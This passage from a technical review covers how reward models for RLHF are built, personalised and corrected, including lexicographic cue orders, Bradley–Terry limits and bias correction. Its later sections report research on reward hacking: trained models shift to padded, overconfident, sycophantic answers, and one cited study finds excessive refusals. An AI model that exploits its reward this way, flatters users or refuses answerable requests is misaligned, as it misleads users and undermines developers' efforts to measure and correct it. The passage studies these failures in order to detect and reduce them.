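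Peng and colleagues also recruited 36 people for the mushroom task, 12 for each type of query, and the combined method again learned fastest. People who answered feature queries without descriptions took longer than those who only made comparisons, and found it harder to express their preferences. People who answered the same feature queries and also wrote descriptions showed no significant increase in time or difficulty, which is odd because they had more to do. With 12 people per group, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

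A more serious limit is that the participants weren't reporting their own preferences. Peng and colleagues gave them a reward function, trained them to calculate each mushroom's tastiness and asked them to answer accordingly. The participants could name the relevant features because they had just read them. Annotators of chatbot responses would have to work out what had influenced their choices, and Wu's experiment, in which most people justified choices they hadn't made, suggests that they often can't. An annotator's failure to mention a feature is also poor evidence that it didn't matter, since the NVIDIA annotators mentioned fewer attributes than their predecessors, who had more room to explain themselves. If an annotator dislikes long answers but mentions only accuracy, the extra pairs will teach the reward model that length is irrelevant.

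Exchanging features is also much harder in text. Peng and colleagues note that the toxicity levels of two chatbot answers can't be swapped as easily as the weights of two mushrooms. Some preferences may not break down into features at all. Their example is a person who prefers footballs to basketballs but has no opinion about bounciness, colour or size.

Researchers in robotics have tried to shorten the list of cues before asking anyone. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm has to learn from demonstrations which objects to take into account. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 a description of the task and eight candidate features, of which four mattered (a laptop, a table, a person and a cup of coffee) and four were distractors such as a fork. They asked it which features a typical person would consider necessary, so that the robot could request more demonstrations about any of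 those that the first demonstrations had left unclear. A language model's guess costs almost nothing compared with human labels. But the guess can only cover cues that people are supposed to care about, and it may miss those they use without meaning to, such as a confident tone.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) target comparisons at the features that earlier teaching left unresolved, and tell the person which features each question is about. In simulation, this targeting improved on standard methods of choosing queries by up to 30.8% when there were few queries. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each improved the learned reward. The approach is clearly useful for robot tasks, but it carries a risk for preference data, because telling annotators to attend to a feature may increase its influence on their choice. Hosking and colleagues saw a similar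 effect when annotators had just checked an answer for errors.

### Fitting a new person's weights over shared features

There is another way to need few comparisons, and it doesn't require sparse weights. If the list of features is short, even a reward that uses all of them has few weights to learn. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, learn such a list from many people's choices and then reuse it for each new person. Person h has the reward

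r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, the φ's are features that everyone shares, and the w's are that person's weights. Training on the original annotators produces both. For a new person, the system keeps the φ's fixed and estimates only the w's. This is an ordinary logistic regression with perhaps 32 unknowns, compared with 2,048 in the earlier example.

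Barreto and colleagues tested this on simulated people who were deliberately not sparse. Each one either liked or disliked every one of 13 features, with equal strength. The features included the length of a response, its number of adverbs and how many of its words were synonyms of words in the prompt. The reward model never saw this list and had to learn its own features from the choices. After 10 comparisons from a new person, a version with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of that person's other preferences. Thirty comparisons were enough for good adaptation, and more helped only slightly. (Thirteen likes and dislikes allow 8,192 different people, and ten comparisons have only 1,024 possible outcomes, so ten could not have identified everyone exactly.)

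Two comparisons show how much the results depended on the shared features. Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained without knowing who gave which label, and refitted only its last layer to the new person. It did no better than with no adaptation. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in their prompts, predicted the choices no better than chance. These tastes were artificial, though, and a language model might predict a real person's tastes more accurately.

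Learning the shared features takes a lot of data from many people. Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound that doesn't shrink to zero with a fixed group of annotators, even if each one labels unlimited pairs, because the group may not represent everyone else. For a fixed budget of labels, the bound is smallest when every label comes from a newly drawn annotator. But one label provides very little information about that annotator's weights, so a developer would probably have to compromise between recruiting more annotators and collecting more labels from each.

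Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, proves that efficient learning of this kind also requires people's weights to vary in every direction that could change which response is best for someone. Suppose every annotator who values jokes values brevity equally. The system can't learn the two weights separately from their choices, so it will struggle with a new user who wants long, funny answers. Kang analyses a simple method that repeatedly fits the model and uses the responses that currently look best. Its total shortfall compared with ideal responses stays below a fixed limit when the condition holds, but when the condition fails, the shortfall keeps growing for a broad class of methods. The proof assumes that each person's favourite response beats the alternatives by some minimum margin, which is a strong assumption for chatbot answers that differ by a few words.

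It is unsettled whether this works for real people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the same design and reports AUC gains of 10–15% over a single shared reward, with fewer than ten answers from each new user. One of its two datasets was PRISM. Barreto and colleagues also went beyond simulated tastes by treating publicly available reward models as "users". With 50 comparisons, their method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. But they had first kept only the pairs on which at least three of these users disagreed with the majority, where personalisation could help most.

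Eldagla and colleagues found no such benefit on PRISM or Community Alignment. Their model gives each person the population's weights plus a personal adjustment. On Community Alignment, setting every adjustment to zero changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, even though half of the 200 people had made 225 or more comparisons. They then fitted adjustments for 60 new people. With five comparisons each, the personal rewards did 1.2 points worse than the shared one, and they never did better than it with up to 50.

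The method can find personal differences when they are large. On simulated people who often disagreed, a single shared reward predicted 52% of choices and personal rewards predicted 91%. When Eldagla and colleagues planted two opposing tastes in PRISM's own responses, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker differences, or ones that the network's features don't represent well.

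Eldagla and colleagues also found a bug in the published code for LoRe, which uses shared features in a similar way. The code stored chosen responses as plain text and rejected ones as a list, so every rejected response reached the reward model in square brackets and quotation marks. Annotators never saw this formatting, but it predicted nearly every label, and the model reached about 98% accuracy on held-out pairs. After the bug was fixed, accuracy fell to about 59%. They report this bug only for LoRe, so it doesn't explain the gains in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and the disagreement over PRISM remains.

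Their result is easier to reconcile with that of Movva and colleagues, who slightly improved predictions on Community Alignment by personalising one weight, for prose versus lists. A single weight takes far fewer comparisons to learn than a mixture of eight shared directions, and Movva and colleagues chose the feature on which annotators differed most. Perhaps people share most of their weights and differ strongly on only a few. A sparse model would then be more useful for describing how each person differs from the average than for describing the average, and the ℓ1 penalty would be better applied to the personal adjustments, measured along named features.

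## Learning rules that consider cues in order of priority

Assuming that reward weights are sparse reduces the data needed to learn them only if most weights are zero. This may not be true even of a judge who uses few cues per decision. Someone who checks cues in a fixed order and decides on the first one that differs between the options may look at only two cues in a typical pair. But every cue on the list decides some pairs, so none can have a weight of zero.

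### Writing a cue order as weights

Suppose an annotator checks five yes-or-no cues in this order: whether a response answers the question, whether its code runs, whether it cites a source, whether it uses a list, and whether it greets the user. A linear reward with weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduces all of this annotator's choices, because each weight is larger than all the later ones combined. For example, the first cue is worth 16 points, and the other four together are worth at most 15. Schmitt and Martignon (2006), in *On the Complexity of Learning Lexicographic Strategies*, use powers of two as weights in the same way for any number of cues.

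If the last weight were zero, two responses that differ only in the greeting would tie, although the annotator clearly prefers one. The attention claim therefore holds for this annotator, but the weight claim does not. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (Goswami, Mitra and Sen, 2021) distinguishes such a person from one who cares about only one attribute. Only the second person's reward has a single non-zero weight, but both people make the same choice whenever the options differ on the first cue.

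The later weights often matter little for prediction. If the cues vary independently and each differs in half of all pairs, the first cue decides 50% of comparisons, the second 25% and the third 12.5%, for a total of 87.5%. A reward with only those three weights would match about 94% of the annotator's choices if the remaining pairs were decided at random.

These figures depend on how often the cues differ. The two responses differed on refusal in 16% of Arena's pairs. If every cue differed that rarely, the first three would decide 41% of comparisons. If the responses always differed on the first cue, that cue would decide every comparison, and the labels would contain no information about the other four. The same annotator could therefore seem to have one weight, three or many, depending on which pairs the dataset contains.

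Cues with more than two values need larger weights. If the first cue is a whole number and the second is a score from 0 to 100, the first needs a weight of at least 101. If both cues can take any value on a continuous scale, no reward function can reproduce the order. Each value of the first cue would need its own separate interval on the number line, and a continuous scale has more values than the number of separate intervals that can fit on the line.

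### Why Bradley–Terry still errs

Weights that reproduce the choices can still give the wrong probabilities, because the Bradley–Terry model assigns more certainty to a choice when the reward gap is larger. With weights of 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, a response that wins on the first cue and loses on all the others leads by 1 point, so the model predicts that the annotator will choose it 73% of the time. A response that wins on all five cues leads by 31 points, so the predicted probability is practically 100%. But the annotator decided both pairs on the first cue alone and has no reason to be surer about one than the other.

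Peltola, Jokinen and Kaski (2019), in *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic*, assume instead that the judge makes mistakes equally often, no matter which cue decides the choice. The version of take-the-best in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) also ignores how far apart the options are on the deciding cue.

To see how much this matters, suppose an annotator uses two yes-or-no cues in order and slips on 10% of the pairs that differ. If the cues are independent and each differs in half of all pairs, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights are about 2.54 and 1.35. They give these probabilities that the annotator makes the choice the cue order requires:

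| Pair | True probability | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Differs only on the first cue | 90% | 93% |
| Differs only on the second cue | 90% | 79% |
| Both cues favour the same response | 90% | 98% |
| The cues favour different responses | 90% | 77% |

The fitted model picks the right winner in every row, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the errors in its predicted probabilities. These errors grow as the list of cues gets longer. With three such cues, when the first favours one response and the other two favour its rival, the model's predicted probability that the first response wins falls to about 63%.

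Bradley–Terry may describe real judges better than it describes this annotator. In Atun and colleagues' experiment, people who seemed to decide by one attribute were less confident when the other attributes favored the other option. If they also made more errors on those pairs, a model that ties certainty to the reward gap would be partly right about them.

### Ignoring small differences can make choices circular

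A strict cue order is hard to defend when cues come in degrees. If accuracy comes first, a response with one trivial slip fewer must win, however badly written it is. Goswami and colleagues consider the rule unreasonable mainly because of such marginal cases. The obvious repair is to ignore small differences on the first cue, but Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed that this can make choices circular. Tversky's example concerned job applicants with different intelligence and experience. Here is a version with three chatbot responses:

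| Response | Factual errors | Clarity out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 1 | 4 |

An annotator cares most about errors, but when two responses differ by only one error, chooses the clearer one. Response A has one more error than B but is clearer, and B has one more error than C but is clearer, so the annotator prefers A to B and B to C. But C has two fewer errors than A, so the annotator prefers C to A.

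No reward can score A above B, B above C and C above A, so any single reward gets at least one of the three pairs wrong. If the pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score. The same happened with the cycle that came from pooling three annotators, but this cycle comes from one person who applies one rule without error.

Tversky looked for such cycles in choices between gambles. Each gamble showed the prize in dollars and the chance of winning as a slice of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. He screened 18 students, kept the eight whose initial choices suggested a threshold, and had them choose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight made circular choices, and the pattern was statistically significant for five of them. When asked afterwards, the students were almost certain their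 preferences were consistent. In a separate group of 36, the number who met the screening criterion fell from 13 to 6 when the steps in probability were larger.

Tversky designed these gambles to produce cycles, but *Transitivity of preferences* re-examines his data along with more than 20 other studies and argues that unambiguous evidence of circular preferences is lacking. Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles that one well-known threshold rule predicts. Cycles within one person are therefore probably uncommon, at least with gambles, so it isn't safe to assume that they explain much of the noise in preference labels.

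Tversky also proved that a judge who uses every cue can still make circular choices. In his model, the judge compares two options cue by cue, turns each difference into an advantage for one side, and adds up the advantages. With three or more cues, the choices are guaranteed to be free of cycles only if every advantage is proportional to the difference behind it. A judge who gives a large difference more than its proportional share will choose in a circle among some set of options. A reward model can't reproduce these cycles, because it scores each response separately and compares only the totals.

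### What a standard reward model recovers

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that Bradley–Terry assumes only reward differences matter and preferences don't form cycles, and that both assumptions are violated in practice. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out exactly when Bradley–Terry can represent a set of choices and what it learns when it can't.

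Their condition concerns odds. There must be a positive number h for each response such that the odds of choosing A over B equal h(A)/h(B). It follows that odds multiply along a chain:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

An annotator with a strict cue order and a 10% error rate breaks this condition even though the choices form no cycle. Suppose the order ranks three responses A, B, C. The odds favor the higher-ranked response 9 to 1 in every pair, but the condition requires 81 to 1 for A over C, a probability of 98.8% instead of 90%. If the three pairs are equally common, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts 84% for A over B and for B over C, and 96% for A over C.

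Pukdee and colleagues prove that with enough data, minimising the usual training loss gives the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the true ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data. The learned reward therefore depends on which comparisons a developer collects. If the pair A and C appeared ten times as often as each of the others, the fitted probabilities would be about 76% for the neighbouring pairs and 91% for A over C, even though the annotator and the responses were the same. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would not correct the error.

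A good Bradley–Terry fit doesn't show that people judge by adding up cues, either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model always fits if, for each prompt, one process generates the winning responses and another independently generates the losing ones. The reward is then

r(x, y) = log( p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x) )

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that the winning and losing processes produce response y to prompt x. A large part of the Skywork data comes close to this case, because one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones. A reward fitted to those pairs estimates which of the two models was more likely to have written a response. It could fit very well whatever rule human annotators use.

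### Finding the best order

A developer who suspects that people consider cues in order of priority can try to learn that order directly. Five yes-or-no cues can be ordered in 120 ways, and each cue can count for or against a response, which gives 3,840 possible rules. A computer can try them all. With 32 cues there are about 10⁴⁵ rules, which is too many to try.

Schmitt and Martignon show that finding the cue order that makes the fewest mistakes on a list of comparisons is NP-hard. No fast general method is known for problems this hard, and one is unlikely to exist. Even guaranteeing an order whose number of mistakes is within a fixed multiple of the minimum is impossible in reasonable time, unless every problem in the class NP can be solved quickly (P = NP).

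Their results also show why take-the-best can go wrong. It ranks each cue by how often the cue is right among all pairs that differ on it. In one of their examples, three cues are right in 100%, 50% and 67% of such pairs, so take-the-best puts the third cue ahead of the second. But the second cue is wrong only on pairs that the first cue has already decided, so putting it ahead of the third gives the right answer for every pair.

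A greedy method avoids this mistake. It chooses the cue that makes the fewest errors, removes every pair on which that cue differs, and repeats with the remaining pairs. Schmitt and Martignon prove that this always finds an order without errors if one exists. But for n cues, it can make up to n times as many errors as the best order, and they construct cases in which it makes at least n/2 times as many. Human labels always contain some inconsistency, so a developer can't count on a perfect order.

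These are worst cases, and ordinary data may be much easier. Peltola and colleagues search for a good rule by moving one cue at a time to a better position or reversing its direction, with some randomness. On four benchmark datasets, including city populations and professors' salaries, one pass through the cues was enough to find good rules. Their method predicted better than logistic regression on three of the four. On the fourth, which concerned cars' fuel consumption, logistic regression predicted better except with the smallest training set. Letting their model ignore small differences improved its predictions considerably on the fuel data but made them slightly worse on two of the other datasets.

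The amount of data needed is less of an obstacle. Schmitt and Martignon prove that, again in the worst case, the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of cues, as it does for a linear reward without sparsity. But if each cue differs in half of all pairs, the first seven cues decide more than 99% of them. There are about 2⁸⁴ ways to choose seven cues from 2,048, put them in order and give each a direction, so in principle 84 error-free comparisons might be enough to identify the right one. This number grows with the logarithm of the number of cues. Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) found a similar relationship in *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, where the data are the products that past customers chose. With such data, a computer can also find the best fixed order quickly.

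Fargier and colleagues also allow the order of cues to change with the options. In their example, someone planning a holiday first decides whether to leave now or next month, and considers the means of transport second only if leaving next month. An annotator's cue order could likewise depend on the prompt, with working code first for a programming question and tone first for a condolence note.

### Learning the cues as well as their order

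All these methods need a list of cues. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, present a method called LORI that learns the cues too. It replaces the single reward with an ordered series of reward functions r₁, r₂, …, r_k. For each function there are three possible results:

P(A is clearly better on rᵢ) = σ( αᵢ( rᵢ(A) − rᵢ(B) − εᵢ ) )

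P(B is clearly better on rᵢ) = σ( αᵢ( rᵢ(B) − rᵢ(A) − εᵢ ) )

P(no clear difference on rᵢ) = 1 minus the other two

The threshold εᵢ says how large a difference must be to count, and αᵢ says how consistently the judge applies it. With two reward functions, the probability of choosing A is

P(A over B) = P(A clearly better on r₁) + P(no clear difference on r₁) × P(A clearly better on r₂)

Each additional function adds another term of the same kind. With one function and a threshold of zero, the model is the Bradley–Terry model. The formula leaves some probability unassigned when the options tie on every function, and Hüyük and colleagues break these ties at random in their simulations. Because small differences can count as ties, the model can also represent circular choices.

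In their first medical example, Hüyük and colleagues simulated cancer treatment. The simulated clinicians' first priority is keeping the patient's average white blood cell count above five, and their second is shrinking the tumour. The researchers generated 1,000 comparisons between courses of treatment and fitted either two ordered rewards or one. The ordered rewards correctly predicted 92.4% of new comparisons, and the single reward 89.1%. They then trained treatment policies on these rewards. The simulated experts preferred the policy trained on LORI's ordered rewards to the clinicians' original policy 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the policy trained on a single reward and 75.1% for the best possible policy.

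Part of this advantage may come from the shape of LORI's reward functions rather than from priority. They could level off above a learned cap, as the simulated clinicians' concern about blood cells did, whereas the single reward was a straight line. LORI's results also varied a good deal across the five runs. But LORI's extra flexibility barely reduced its accuracy when the simulated experts used one weighted sum. It predicted 96.9% of their choices, compared with 97.0% for the single reward.

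The second example uses real decisions about who received donated livers in the United States in 2019, with 4,070 patients and about 2.45 million comparisons. Hüyük and colleagues described each possible match by the patient's need, estimated from survival without a transplant, and by the benefit, the extra days of life that the transplant would bring. The fitted rewards were

single reward: r = 0.0086 × benefit + 0.0137 × need

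LORI: r₁ = 0.0001 × benefit + 0.0139 × need, with a threshold of 0.89

LORI: r₂ = 0.0562 × benefit + 0.0002 × need, with a threshold of 1.88

Under the single reward, 1.6 extra days of benefit always make up for one day of need. LORI instead found two rewards in order of priority, the first almost entirely need and the second almost entirely benefit. Dividing the first threshold by the weight on need gives about 65 days, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need larger than this. The fitted formula supports a weaker claim, because a patient with greater need but far less to gain has only an even chance of being preferred when the difference in need is 65 days, and about an 87% chance when it is 200 days.

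Two steps taken by different people can also produce the same pattern as one judge who considers cues in order. For example, the American allocation system offers each liver to patients according to how sick they are, and their clinicians may then decline it in the hope of a more beneficial match.

The LORI paper predicts that a short series of rewards will usually be enough, for the same reason that three cues can decide 87.5% of comparisons. It simulates a judge with ten ordered rewards and fits models with one to ten rewards to 10,000 comparisons. The error fell sharply as the number of rewards rose to three, and stopped falling after seven.

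### Preferences between chatbot responses

No published study appears to have fitted lexicographic rewards to people's choices between language-model responses. The closest work trains language models to follow an order of priorities that developers chose. *SPA* (2025) treats training as a lexicographic problem, with an objective such as harmlessness first and helpfulness second. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) protects a primary objective while adding others, in mathematics, tool use and safety. Neither paper provides evidence about what annotators prioritize.

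Developers could adapt LORI to such data fairly easily. Its reward functions can be neural networks, so a reward model could output two or three numbers per response instead of one and learn the thresholds during ordinary training. This model and a standard one may pick the same winners, so developers would need to compare their predicted probabilities. It would also help to know which annotator gave each label, because pooled labels from annotators with different first cues can look like those of one judge who weighs everything, as the earlier example of three one-cue annotators showed.

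Existing datasets are poorly suited to testing for cycles or for the odds rule. OpenAI's labelers ranked whole sets of responses for InstructGPT, and a ranking can't contain a cycle even if the labeler's choices between pairs would have. NVIDIA collected several labels per pair but only two responses per prompt, so there is no third response through which to multiply the odds. A direct test would show the same annotators three or more responses to each prompt, one pair at a time with pairs from other prompts in between, and repeat each pair often enough to estimate the odds.

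## What happens when a reward built on a few cues is optimised or corrected

A reward model that scores little besides length can be quite accurate on ordinary preference pairs, because longer answers often contain more information. But training a language model to maximise that reward changes the answers it writes, and the longer ones among these new answers may no longer be better.

### A cue that works until a model trains on it

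The RLHF objective has a known solution. The ideal trained model gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β sets the penalty for drifting from that model. A rare response can therefore become common if its score is high enough.

Suppose a model gives three kinds of answers to a question. Brief answers have 100 words and a true quality of 5 out of 10, thorough ones have 300 words and a quality of 8, and padded ones have 700 words and a quality of 3. The reward is one point per 100 words. The last column covers only pairs of answers of different kinds.

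| | Brief | Thorough | Padded | Average quality | Longer answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.0% | 6.45 | 96% |
| β = 2 | 24.6% | 65.5% | 9.9% | 6.77 | 64% |
| β = 1 | 6.1% | 44.4% | 49.5% | 5.34 | 10% |
| β = 0.5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 98.4% | 3.08 | 0% |

On the model's ordinary answers, this reward scores the better answer higher 96% of the time. A little training to increase the reward improves the answers, because thorough answers mostly replace brief ones. With more training, padded answers become the most common, and longer answers tend to be worse.

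Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair the same way and still produce trained models as different as those in the second and third rows.

### Which features preference training uses

In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) studied what preference training changes in two small Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They froze each model and trained only an adapter that could turn sparse autoencoder features up or down at one layer. The adapter learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A language model then used the features' descriptions to classify some as "style" (e.g. punctuation and lists) and others as "alignment" (e.g. honesty and safety).

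Style features made up a larger share of the active features in the adapter's changes than in the untouched model. Their share was 155% higher for the smaller model and 256% higher for the larger, while the share of alignment features was 44% and 54% lower. To find out which changes mattered, Ferrao and colleagues switched off one group at a time. In the smaller model, the training loss rose from 2.58 to 5.12 without the style changes, but only to 2.63 without the alignment changes. In the larger model, it rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes.

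A reward model labelled these pairs, so the adapter may have learned what that model scores highly. The result therefore doesn't show that people reward style over honesty. It also doesn't point to a few cues, since 15,391 features counted as style in the smaller model and 1,889 in the larger.

The adapter also badly damaged the models. The larger one's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.7% to zero, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Ferrao and colleagues think this is partly because the training method has no explicit penalty for drifting from the original model. The larger model kept its accuracy on mathematics when all its weights were trained by the same method, so ordinary training may well use different features.

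They then retrained the adapters with the style features blocked. Switching off these features after training had raised the larger model's loss to 3.21, but retraining without them gave a loss of 2.62, almost as low as before. The adapter had evidently learned to use other features that largely replaced the blocked ones.

### Removing one of two cues

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) that something similar happens when developers correct a reward model for one bias, such as a preference for length. The correction removes one way to score well, and training relies more on others.

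A simplified version of their mathematics shows how. Suppose the cues follow bell curves in the starting model's answers, and we measure each in standard deviations. If the reward is a weighted sum of three cues, training shifts the average of cue j by

(θ₁ρⱼ₁ + θ₂ρⱼ₂ + θ₃ρⱼ₃) / β

where θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ are the weights and ρⱼ₁ is the correlation between cue j and cue 1 (each cue has a correlation of 1 with itself). A cue with zero weight still shifts if it correlates with cues that have weight. A sparse reward can therefore change a great many properties of a model's answers.

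Now suppose that only accuracy matters to users, but the reward model also scores two spurious cues, length and confidence, with a weight of 1 on all three. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because longer answers contain more caveats, and 0.3 with accuracy. Confidence and accuracy are unrelated. With β = 1, the averages shift like this:

| | Length | Confidence | Accuracy |
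|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scores all three | +0.8 | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Reward stops scoring length | −0.2 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Removing length from the reward makes answers shorter, as intended. But confidence rises twice as much as before, even though its weight hasn't changed, because rewarding length had been holding it down. Accuracy improves less, because rewarding length had also favoured more accurate answers.

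### The length-penalty experiment

To test this on a real model, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a recent Skywork reward model. The algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each prompt (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

A token is a word or part of a word. The researchers used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8 and trained four models at each penalty, with different random seeds. They then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on TriviaQA, where a model has to produce the answer itself. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also stated how likely the answer was to be right.

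| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of being right | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, but the models became less accurate on open questions, slightly more confident, and worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU accuracy would have missed these problems. Training without a penalty caused none of them. Most of the changes at λ = 4 were too small to distinguish from chance.

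Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence. This is plausible because earlier studies found that reward models score confident answers above hedged ones, and a length penalty discourages hedging. But accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by only 4. The penalty might have made the models worse at open questions in some other way, with the small rise in confidence as a side effect. They didn't test whether the reward depended more on confidence among the new answers, or whether the models refused more questions. The results also varied a good deal between seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8.

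So the experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm that the obvious checks miss, but weaker evidence about which behaviour optimisation favoured instead of length. That behaviour probably depends on the models involved. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier study that used the same kind of penalty with a different reward model and three other language models. The remaining problem in that study was excessive caution, with models refusing requests they should have answered.

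A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy by favouring answers that endorse the user. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, Lamparth and colleagues found that answers endorsing the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In their own experiment, though, the penalty had no significant effect on how often models abandoned an answer when a user questioned it.

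### Why a fixed test cannot tell removal from relocation

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of test responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such check can reliably show whether the correction removed a bias or just moved it, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response.

The proof uses four starting models with the same reward, correction and test set. The table below adapts it to the example above, using a test set in which length, confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated. The correction removes the weight on length, and the last three columns show the effect on the trained model.

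| Length's correlation with confidence | Length's correlation with accuracy | Confidence | Accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | no change | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success, but with a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | no change | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correlations are those in each starting model's own answers. Each test score is the same in all four rows because the test responses, their true quality and both versions of the reward don't change. The outcomes differ only because the starting models differ, and the test set contains no information about those models. Adding more test questions or measuring more cues on the same responses therefore wouldn't help predict the outcomes.

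Under this classification, any change in another spurious cue counts as "substitution", including a fall. This is broader than the word suggests, because few people would describe a fall as pressure moving onto that cue. In the original proof, the second spurious cue falls in two of the four cases.

Fixed tests can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy predicted performance after optimisation fairly well. The rank correlation was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several answers and 0.61 after reinforcement learning.

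If the test responses come from the starting model, a developer can also estimate what training will do by weighting each response by e^(r/β). The estimate fails when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes. In the example with three kinds of answer, a sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no padded answers.

A reliable way to check a correction is to compare the model trained on the original reward with the model trained on the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the changes in true quality and in the other spurious cues are together enough to identify the outcome of the correction. They recommend using at least two different starting models and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. The check can only rule out a shift onto the cues it measures. It also requires a separate measure of true quality, which is easy to get for trivia questions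 but hard to get for most conversations.

They then looked for this evidence in 30 published studies of bias correction and found that none reported all of it. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others reported an improvement after optimisation but didn't report what happened to a stated list of other cues. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in true quality after optimisation. Many of these corrections may work well, but the published evidence isn't enough to show that they do.

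Two of the five failures come from Lamparth and colleagues' tests of published length corrections, in which five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt. One correction estimates the typical score for each length and subtracts it. Across all prompts in AlpacaEval, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But picking the best answer only involves comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average absolute correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. On mathematics problems, one reward model's picks fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%.

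The other correction, by a team that includes some of the same researchers, removes an internal direction associated with length. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval. For four of them, the corrected model's picks beat the original's slightly more than half the time, but for the fifth they won 46.2% of the time.

### Separating causes from stand-ins

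Correcting one named cue at a time leaves every unnamed cue available. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose a reward model called CausalRM that needs no list of cues. It splits a response's internal representation into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part and calculates the reward from the causal part alone. Training pursues four aims together:

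- The causal part should predict the preference labels.
- The causal part should contain as little other information as possible.
- The two parts together should be enough to rebuild the original representation.
- A second predictor, which sees only the non-causal part, should be unable to predict the labels.

Yang and colleagues report more accurate reward models, better language models after RLHF, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy, in both mathematics and dialogue. The method requires retraining the reward model with extra components and choosing four settings that balance its aims against each other.

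However, these aims only separate information that predicts the labels from information that doesn't, and both causes and stand-ins can predict the labels. If annotators check facts and the more confident answer is usually the accurate one, confidence predicts the labels. Training then favours putting confidence in the causal part. The limit on information may remove cues that predict the labels weakly, or cues that add nothing once the model has detected the real reason. But a strong stand-in for something the model can't detect should survive, and that is the most worrying kind. To identify it as a stand-in, the model would need pairs in which the stand-in doesn't vary with the real reason.

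### Editing out chosen cues

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, go back to naming the cues but avoid retraining the reward model. Their method changes only its last step, which multiplies the internal representation h by a list of weights w to get the score. For each of seven attributes, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, they train a detector and find the direction C in which h tends to move when the attribute increases. The edit is

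new w = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C

With λ = 1, the score no longer varies linearly with the detected attribute in the data used to find C. With λ above 1, the attribute starts to lower the score. Liu and colleagues choose the λ that changes scores the most without lowering accuracy on held-out ordinary preferences by more than two percentage points. For each new dataset, the program then applies up to four edits, choosing the attributes that seem to affect scores most. It doesn't need labels showing which responses people preferred.

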